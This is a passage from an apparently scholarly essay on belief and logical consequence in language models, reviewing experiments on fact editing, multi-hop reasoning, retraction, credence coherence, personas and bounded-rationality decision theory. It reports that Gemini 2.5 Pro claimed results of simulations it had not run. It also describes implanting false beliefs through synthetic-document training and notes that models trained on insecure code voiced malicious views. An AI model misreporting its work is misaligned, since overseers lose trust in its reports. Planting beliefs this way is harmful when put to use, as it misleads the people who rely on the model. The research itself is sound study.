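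Tests of similar methods suggest that it helps only a little. In one method that Shi compared, the model writes about five questions per edit, answers them with the new fact in its prompt, and trains on its own answers. This raised accuracy on the two-step questions from 30 per cent to between 34 and 38 per cent. In another method, a separate language model writes practice questions for each edit. This helped only with questions whose answers were already in the training text.

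Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even stricter limit. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The models correctly answered up to 76 per cent of two-step questions about people in this group. They answered only 1 or 2 per cent of those about everyone else, even though they could recall most of the single facts. The result was the same across nine ways of writing the extra text. The models seem to have learned more facts about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. However, these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and larger ones do better.

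Training on much more varied text can make a new fact spread further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from believable news items to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing selected weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true.

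One of the false facts Slocum and colleagues gave models was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They tested whether the models would use it in related tasks by asking for a smart oven program, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models with the fact in their prompt and models trained on documents containing it tended to answer as if it were true, but models with edited weights mostly did not.

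The prompted models often gave up the fact when challenged. The document-trained models usually kept it, even after four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions, but they gave up the most absurd claims more often. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The strictest version picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the models disbelieved the falsehoods it picked out, since the classifier may be detecting some other quirk of synthetic text.

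This is the best evidence that training can implant something that behaves like a belief, but it is weaker evidence that models infer the consequences. Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a detailed description of a world where the fact is true, and the description included some of the fact's implications, so a model may have read about hotter bakeries before anyone asked it about bakery safety. The more remote effects are harder to explain this way. For instance, a model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

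### One pass or written reasoning

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models facts about invented couples to measure how much written reasoning helps them combine facts. Two such facts were "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 couples, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. The test used another 243 couples, for whom the models had seen only the single facts. All four models, including GPT-4o, did well when they could write out their reasoning, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", but did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately.

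On the access account of belief, these models believe that Russ's spouse was born in Showing if the limit allows a sentence of reasoning, but not if it allows only a single pass. The result doesn't show that a single pass is too short, because writing "Hay" both gives the model more passes and turns the name from something the model produces into something it reads, and either change could explain the improvement.

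Balesni and colleagues tested one way in which a single pass through the model could be too short. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so the model must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50 per cent, but the model did no better than guessing. The researchers then forced the right order by training the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and accuracy still didn't improve. They suspect that the model represents "Hay" differently when it is about to output the name than when it looks up facts about Hay. Shi's later experiments on edited facts support this.

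Models can combine facts in one pass under easier conditions. They had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly, although it knew the real-world fact about 65 per cent of the time.

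Reasoning in writing doesn't always enable a model to draw the consequences of new facts. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, asking for written reasoning helped much less than moving representations between layers. Their training data contained only single facts, while the models that learned about Russ and Hay had practised answering two-step questions in writing, which may explain the difference.

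For facts that a model learned in its original training, the length of the computation matters more. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts would connect Tesla to radon. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gives no information about Tesla or radon, but the model can use the extra positions for computation. The table gives the share of correct answers.

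| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures may be too high, because users can't switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

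Written reasoning adds computation and also records the intermediate answer, whereas filler only adds computation. The gains from filler therefore show that some of these models had the facts in usable form but too little computation to combine them. The number of steps isn't the only difficulty, since finding a fact in the weights in the middle of a pass seems to be much harder than finding it in the prompt. In another test, with tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and the question repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and got more than 75 per cent of four-step questions right.

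Among smaller models, the ability to draw consequences from learned facts has improved slowly with size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that asks for a person's birth year, which the model can work out only through facts about another person. Every model got at least 99 per cent right on the one-step version. On the two-step version most scored close to chance, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, reached about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

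### Mistakes a model can recognise

Even when a model can reason before answering, it may not look for consequences that would change its answer. Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, six of their false facts and told it to think critically about possible contradictions with the rest of its knowledge. Allowing it up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning barely changed how often it endorsed the false facts. It rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning. But a different question can reveal the conflict. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

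In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) treat conflicts like this as failures to meet epistemic obligations. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France, it has a positive obligation to answer "France" when asked which country Paris is in, and a negative obligation not to answer "Portugal". This resembles Jago's view that judgements commit an agent to their consequences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou assume which answers create which obligations, so they don't settle how remote a consequence a model can be obliged to accept.

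Their test compares the proofs a model writes with its judgements about single steps. They gave models 300 problems in propositional logic, each with a list of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. A program checked every step of the models' proofs. The researchers then took one faulty step from each proof that had any and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step was valid. In one faulty step, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15".

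All nine models rejected all of their own faulty steps. They also gave counterexamples, so they weren't just saying no to everything. On average, they rated the questions between trivial and easy. In Parikh's terms, the models were incoherent and not merely incomplete, because they had asserted steps that they denied when asked directly.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou summarise this in an index of stability. If *f* is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects, the index is

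1 − ln(1 + 5*f*)/ln 6.

GPT-5.2 had the best score. Of its 300 proofs, 58 conflicted with its own judgements, so *f* is 0.19 and the index is 0.62. The chance that any given proof conflicts is therefore 19 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst score. The paper puts GPT-5.2's chance at nearly 40 per cent, but this misreads the index, which uses the logarithm to penalise small shares more heavily.

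When a model can't find a proof, it may fill the gap with steps that don't follow. This is a more likely explanation for these errors than chance. Rare random slips would also spoil some long proofs, and a model would probably judge the same step correctly on a second look, but such slips would be spread thinly over many proofs. Gemini 3.1 made more than 1,000 errors, concentrated in 61 proofs. If the model is filling gaps, asking about each step would get it to recognise its mistakes, but it still couldn't prove the consequence.

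### When the support for a conclusion is withdrawn

An agent should sometimes keep a conclusion after losing one reason for it. Suppose someone tells an agent directly that the key is in the house, and the agent also has the three sentences of KEY. If the speaker then withdraws the statement, the agent should still believe it, because KEY entails it. An agent that drops the belief has failed to draw a consequence of the sentences it still has.

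Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this kind of case. In their simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. Candidate B has priority and the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. In half the cases B also has the highest score and is still the right choice, and in the rest another candidate is. They also used bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of changing situations, and two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

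| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay, no reasoning | Answer should stay, short reasoning | Answer should change, no reasoning | Answer should change, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

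On every task but bAbI, the models did worse when the right answer stayed the same. Many seem to have dropped a conclusion because a reason for it was withdrawn. In some of the written reasoning, a model excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. People might make a similar mistake, since someone who withdraws a statement and repeats the question often expects a different answer.

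All the facts were in the prompt, so the failure can't come from how training stores facts. The wording of the instructions also explains little of the failure. When Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, accuracy in the cases where the answer should stay rose by an average of only 3.2 percentage points. A general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. A short piece of written reasoning added 28 points on the candidate task, so part of the failure comes from too little computation. Even then, about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same were wrong.

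Further training on similar examples helped much more than instructions, but the improvement carried over only modestly and unevenly to other kinds of problems. Older AI programs called truth maintenance systems were designed to handle such cases. They recorded the justification for each conclusion, so when someone withdrew a premise, they could check whether another justification remained. A language model has only the conversation to work from, which still contains the withdrawn statement and the model's own earlier answer.

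## Whether sampled answers express one belief

A language model usually samples its answers, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model recommends a test for a patient seven times out of ten. It may have one degree of belief that the patient is ill and express it unreliably. Its answers to differently worded questions should then be consistent even when they come from different runs. Each run may instead form its own belief, with most runs favouring the test, in which case answers should be more consistent within a run than between runs. Or the model may have no belief about the patient and just follow the wording of the question. Its answers to different wordings should then not be consistent even within a run.

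### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether they had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, whose players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

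The models answered sixteen separate prompts about each case. In three, they estimated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale. In the other thirteen, they made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions came in four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt's instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In the second, the model could take a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. In the third, missing an ill patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that wants the best average result should say yes to all three if its credence that the patient is ill is above 0.2, and no to all three if it is below.

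Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has one hidden degree of belief *z* about each case, and that each answer depends only on *z* and chance. When a prompt asks for a number, the average answer is *z*. When it asks for a decision, the probability *P* of a yes satisfies

*P*/(1 − *P*) = [*z*/(1 − *z*) ÷ *t*/(1 − *t*)]ᵝ.

Here *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how sharply it switches between them. If *t* is 0.2 and *z* is 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 4. The model then says yes with probability 0.8 if β is 1, and about 0.98 if β is 3.

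They estimated *t* and β for each decision prompt from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions ordered correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

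A single number can encode any pattern of answers if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the rules on two domains and two of the three kinds of matched decision, then predicted the third kind of decision in the third domain. For the strongest models, these predictions were still very accurate. The probability such a model output when asked for a number also achieved, alone, over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all its answers combined.

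Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. A model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a 2-to-1 bet on it may therefore still have a stable degree of belief that its betting doesn't reflect. The difference between bets and equivalent decisions had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

On the interpretation account, predicting a model's choices this well is enough to credit it with beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs follow from the model's information. A model that overestimated the risk of kidney disease in everyone over 50 could score just as well. Concordance also depends heavily on differences between cases. Ranking a healthy 25-year-old below a 70-year-old with diabetes is easy, and a model may do so on every run even if its answers about each patient vary between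 runs.

### Runs that reason differently

To measure disagreement about a single case, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case without asking for a number, then continued from each one five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case. About half of the variation between answers to the same case came from differences in the sampled reasoning.

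Suppose that five pieces of reasoning about one patient lead to average estimates of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and that answers after the same reasoning typically differ from their average by 7 points. Differences in reasoning then account for half the variation in the answers. If the rule is to screen at 20 per cent or above, a run that starts from the first piece of reasoning will usually advise against screening, and one that starts from the last will usually advise it.

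In Halpern and Pucella's terms, a piece of sampled reasoning is like a record of some of the coin tosses in the agent's state. It partly determines the answer, and the remaining variation comes from further sampling.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. They could generally predict an answer better, sometimes much better, from other answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning also helped. Runs of the same model therefore seem to share part of their belief and form the rest as they reason.

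One run of a model may then believe something that another run of the same model does not. If one run writes that 11 divides 341 and another gives up after trying 7, only the first has derived that 341 is composite. Smolin and Wilder did not run these experiments on the strongest models, whose runs may agree more.

### Stable answers and entailed ones

If runs can disagree, we might use their agreement to find out which conclusions a model's information supports. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, develop this idea. They treat a language model as a mixture of views, each represented by a possible world with some probability. They then define the "entailment probability" of a response *g* from a prompt *f* as

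1 − *P*(*f* is true and *g* is false).

This is the probability of "if *f* then *g*" in the sense used for KEY, which logicians call the material conditional. It can be high even when *f* gives no support to *g*. Suppose an agent with KEY gives each of its three open worlds a probability of 1/3. "If drawer then coat" is false only in the world where the key is in the drawer but not the coat, so "drawer" entails "coat" with probability 2/3. "If drawer then not coat" is false only in the world where the key is in both, so "drawer" also entails "not coat" with probability 2/3. Yet KEY and "drawer" together entail neither. By this measure, a premise with probability 0.01 entails every sentence with probability at least 0.99.

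Wu and colleagues estimate this quantity only indirectly, by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before a question and checking whether the answers change. For example, they added a sentence about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency, compares 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to altered versions, and is highest when both sets have the same distribution.

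They tested how well this measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and compared it with three others. Self-consistency is the agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, paraphrase consistency is the agreement among answers to reworded prompts, and stated confidence is the model's own rating. The table gives each measure's AUROC, averaged over 16 models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

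| Test | Cross-contextual consistency | Self-consistency | Paraphrase consistency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
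| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Cross-contextual consistency did best on all six tests, though only slightly on some. Wu and colleagues explain that a model can keep giving the same wrong answer when the prompt never changes, and that adding an irrelevant sentence can make it answer differently.

Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence did little better than guessing at predicting the truth. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities were good summaries of their beliefs, in the sense that they predicted the models' other answers. The two results are compatible because a sincerely overconfident model would state probabilities that fit its other answers but predict the truth badly.

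Stability measures how reliably a procedure returns an answer. To find out whether the answer is entailed, we have to compare it with the knowledge base. An agent that always assumes keys are in drawers gives a stable answer that its knowledge doesn't entail, while the agent with time for only one random division may reach an entailed answer on some runs but not others. Wu and colleagues found many school statistics questions on which models were consistently wrong.

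### Credences that do not fit together

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether three models' credences obeyed the laws of probability. They asked the models about related future events, such as a film's score from critics falling in different ranges. They checked whether the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to 1, whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, for almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions together in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

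An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. It will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly $1. But if two people each hold one of these credences, neither has to be irrational. Similarly, if each chat is a separate believer, most of the incoherence that Filbry and colleagues found is disagreement between chats. That disagreement still matters to anyone who relies on several chats at once, since a company that let two such chats each buy a ticket would lose 10 cents.

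Coherence within a chat is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because a model could pick its first number at random and make the others fit. A model's credence can also change within a single run. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model generates a series of answers to one multiple-choice question, its probabilities drift at first, although it has learned nothing new.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models revise their credences. They invented classes of proteins and gave the models all the probabilities they needed, so the prompt entailed the right credence after each experiment. Without written reasoning, every model's credence in the true class ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With written reasoning, recent models were almost exactly right. In a harder version that required simulation,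 Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right credences once it could run code. These failures result largely from too little computation.

Other failures to follow Bayes' rule may have a different cause. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' revised credences with those that Bayes' rule gives from the models' own earlier probabilities. The revisions were nearly Bayesian for some ways of presenting evidence but not others, and the non-Bayesian revisions often led to better performance on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. A model's final answer may therefore use information that was missing from the probabilities it stated first.

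Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' decisions contain information missing from their stated probabilities. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, the diagnosis should add no information about who is ill. It added some in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Taking the diagnosis into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

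Yamin and colleagues describe such an agent as knowing more than it says, but it gave its diagnosis and its probability in separate contexts, which suggests another explanation. The agent may reason differently about a patient in each run and notice something in one that it misses in the other. The diagnosis from one run can then add information to the probability from the other, even if the agent is candid in both. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they inferred a belief from all sixteen answers, a strong model's decisions contained little further information about the truth. However, they used different tasks and a different measure, so the comparison is rough.

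Incoherent credences can still be beliefs that an agent acts on, as Carol's were. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions closely matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have coherent probabilities.

Models can also be inconsistent about what other people believe. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested 12 models on such sentences, attributed to a speaker called Robin. The models generally found the sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions. The models were much more willing to accept the sentences if Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

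Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations could have led her to say the absurd sentence "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it isn't. Most models judged that she would not say the sentence in this situation, yet the same models accepted it as one that could have led her to say it. Having the models write out their reasoning made such mismatches more common. The models seem to apply remembered rules about Moore's paradox without working out what follows from their own view of Robin. The experiment shows that a model can recognise an absurdity without using one consistent account of belief, but it doesn't test whether models believe what they themselves assert.

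### Weights, runs and personas

Whether these conflicts count against a believer depends on what we take the believer to be. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates, including the model as defined by its weights, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona, a stable character that the model adopts.

Suppose someone asks one model in three chats whether 341 is prime. In the first, it finds the factor 11. In the second, it tests divisors only up to 7 and answers "prime". In the third, the user asks it to play a pupil who thinks every number ending in 1 is prime, and it answers "prime" in character.

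| Believer | First chat | Second chat | Third chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No settled belief | No settled belief | No settled belief |
| The single run | Composite | Prime | Unclear, since it is acting a part |
| The persona within one chat | Composite | Prime | Prime |
| The persona across chats | The assistant has conflicting beliefs | The assistant has conflicting beliefs | The pupil believes "prime" |

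The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that a model's beliefs belong to its weights. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he objects that a model identified with its weights is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the last objection, since answers from one run helped predict answers from another. Attributing a belief to the weights predicts the answer in almost every run if training has stored the fact firmly, as with the capital of France, but if the model must work out a consequence, the weights determine only how likely a run is to derive it.

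A language model's beliefs are hard to attribute to a physical computer because one conversation may move between data centres and one processor may handle many conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so nothing lasts long enough to have a mind.

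Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes internal representations from word to word. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line, and this plan guided the line. If a different model takes over a conversation, it has to build new representations from the transcript and might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then has a second mind, while Chalmers holds that the same thread continues. The second model must also repeat any derivation whose conclusion the first represented only internally, such as that 11 divides 341, because it can read only what the first wrote down.

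Personas complicate the case for the single run, because a user can change a model's character partway through a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that such characters can have beliefs, against Birch's claim that users merely imagine them. Some personas recur in unrelated conversations. For example, models trained to write insecure code also expressed malicious views on other subjects. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a model's internal signal of whether a claim is true can change with its persona. If so, a persona may affect what the system treats as true as well as what it says.

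When a model has to derive a belief, the single run is the best candidate for what holds that belief, at least while the model's persona stays the same, because the derivation takes place in that run. Researchers could also use Smolin and Wilder's method to test how much the persona matters, by inferring a degree of belief from a model's answers in one persona and checking how well it predicts the model's answers in another. So far, Smolin and Wilder have used the method only to compare runs and weights.

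## Choosing without knowing what one's beliefs entail

A person, a model or a single run of a model usually has to act before working out everything its beliefs entail. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage admitted that his theory of rational choice made no allowance for this. Under the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, quotes Savage asking whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

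### Options that are logically the same

Savage's expected utility theory describes an option by the outcome it yields in each possible state of the world. For each state, the agent multiplies the utility of the outcome (how much the agent values it) by the probability of the state. The agent then adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If two options yield the same outcome in every possible state, the theory treats them as one option. Cozic (2005) observes in *Impossible states at work* that models of choice inherit logical omniscience from the models of belief they are built on.

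In an example from Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), an agent can take $100 or a box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. The digit is the same in every possible state, so the box's contents are too, and the theory can't represent any doubt about them. A person who can't compute the digit might reasonably think it has a one in ten chance of being 1. The box is then worth $180 on average, so they take it. If the digit is 1, they have chosen the worse option in every possible state, but it is hard to see what they did wrong.

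Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case where following the standard theory would plainly be a mistake. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. According to the theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so even the small effort of looking at the note would be wasted.

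The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that philosophers disagree about how much an agent's limits should affect what rationality requires of it. But Elga and Rayo argue that even someone who thinks a fully rational Watson would know the answer should agree that it is in a sense reasonable for the actual Watson to look.

If we let Watson's credences differ between logically equivalent sentences, the value of an option might depend on how we describe it. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of their left hand. That finger is both the second from the left and the fourth from the right, and pressing the key might have a different expected utility under each description. If the agent knows that both describe the same action, it has no good reason to value them differently. If it hasn't noticed, the difference results from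 missing information, as when someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens would pay more to meet Twain than Clemens.

### Losses that a calculation would reveal

Suppose an agent can have either $341 or 11 × 31 dollars. It is in a hurry, so it rounds the second amount to $300 and pays $20 to get the first instead. Since 11 × 31 is 341, it has lost $20 in every possible world. By the usual Dutch book argument, a sure loss like this shows that the agent is irrational.

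The argument is persuasive when the agent could easily have found the loss by examining its own prices. Carol, with her incoherent credences in X, Y and "X or Y", needed only a few additions. The agent that paid $20 was careless, because it needed only one multiplication. But suppose a seller multiplies two secret 200-digit primes and takes bets on the last digit of the smaller one. The buyer can't work out the digit in a lifetime, so losing the bet is like betting on a race against someone who has already seen the result.

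A sure loss therefore shows that the agent made a mistake only if checking would have been worth the effort. An agent that pays 32 cents for a ticket on "341 is prime" could have avoided the loss by doing five divisions, but saving 32 cents may not be worth that effort. A stranger who sells tickets on whether 341 is prime also probably knows the answer, so a sensible buyer would treat the offer as evidence and lower its credence before accepting. An agent could avoid all such losses by refusing every bet it hadn't fully worked out, but it would then have to turn down Lipman's box. Logical induction sets a weaker standard. It rules out unlimited losses to efficient traders but allows any single loss.

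### Lipman's theory

In his 1999 theory, Lipman adds impossible worlds to the states an agent considers, and infers which ones to add from the agent's preferences after each set of information it might receive. If two logically equivalent sets lead to the same preferences, he assumes that the agent recognises the equivalence. If they lead to different preferences, he adds worlds where one set is true and the other isn't. The agent then maximises expected utility over the possible and impossible worlds. For example, if the box contains $200 and an agent prefers the $100, its states must include an impossible world where the box is empty.

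Lipman gives three reasons not to start with a full list of impossible worlds. Covering bets on each of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would require the agent to have preferences among options defined over at least 100,000 states. Some of the worlds would be very strange, such as one where 200 × 1 isn't 200. The agent would also need sensible preferences after learning inconsistent information, for instance that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*. Lipman's method uses only the preferences the agent has after learning consistent information.

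The theory can explain why the wording of equivalent information affects people's choices. It may also explain why people prefer simple contracts. A contract that guarantees the same income in every possible state is perfect insurance for an omniscient agent. But for someone who can't work out what the clauses imply, income under the contract may vary across the impossible worlds they haven't ruled out. That person may then prefer a simpler contract that covers less.

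Lipman has to assume that if A conveys B to an agent and B conveys C, then A conveys C (transitivity). Agents with limited time violate this assumption. Suppose an agent has time for one step of reasoning. If it learns that a theatre has 11 rows of 31 seats, it can work out that there are 341 seats. If it learns that there are 341 seats, it can work out that an audience of 350 won't fit. But if it learns only about the rows, it runs out of time before reaching the second conclusion. Lipman acknowledges that the assumption excludes such agents. This is a serious limitation, because limited time is the reason most agents fail to be omniscient.

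The theory also leaves out the time and effort that computation takes, and more than one set of impossible worlds can fit the same choices. It doesn't distinguish excusable oversights from foolish ones, since an agent can satisfy all the theory's conditions without recognising that any two different sets of information are equivalent. Lipman intends the impossible worlds to represent what an agent does, so the theory isn't designed to advise the agent.

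### A credence function for each situation

Elga and Rayo want a theory that excuses Watson for not solving the puzzle but criticises him if he is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A single credence function can't do both. If credence must not fall at any obvious step, it can't fall over a long proof made of such steps, even if it is very hard to see that the premise entails the conclusion.

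Their solution is to give the agent several credence functions, one for each kind of situation in which it might have to choose, and to list them in an access table. For the person who can spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in MT, one row covers working on the crossword with "dreamt" in mind and another covers working on it without. Each row has a coherent probability function, and the agent should choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row for its current situation.

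The functions may allow for uncertainty about logic by giving some probability to worlds where words such as "and" and "not" have unusual meanings. In each situation, however, the agent must be certain that these words work normally when they connect sentences it is attending to. For each obvious entailment, a competent agent therefore has at least one row that respects it, but no row has to respect all of them.

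When an agent attends to new sentences, it learns how the connectives apply to them and updates every row. Elga and Rayo use this to model logical thinking. Suppose an associate of Moriarty's offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, because its first part is true exactly when S is, its last part is true exactly when W is, and its middle part rules out S and W both being true. At first, Watson doesn't notice the contradiction. If his credence in the sentence is 0.2, the bet has an expected profit of £15, so he should prefer to accept it.

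Watson can also think before he answers. Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about like any other choice, with an expected utility that depends on Watson's current row. If he is sure that thinking will let him work out whether the sentence is true, he expects to bet only if it is, so his expected profit is 0.2 × £95 = £19. Thinking is therefore worth up to £4 to him.

A fragmented agent does not have a single credence in each sentence. Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing to it whatever beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour as its whole table, which is close to the interpretation account of belief. The requirement on each row can also be too strict. Suppose a poker player is thinking only about whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. She correctly gives "ace" a credence of 4/52, "heart" 13/52 and "ace and heart" 1/52. The model requires a credence of 16/52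 in "ace or heart", but a reasonable person might not have worked that out yet. Elga and Rayo doubt that any concise rule could describe what is obvious to ordinary people.

They also assume perfect memory. Under this assumption, an agent that has attended to every step of a proof in this logic is certain of the conclusion, so the model can't describe someone who follows each step but can't combine them. The model is still a better starting point than Lipman's theory for advising a limited agent, because it includes thinking among the options.

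### What a computation is worth

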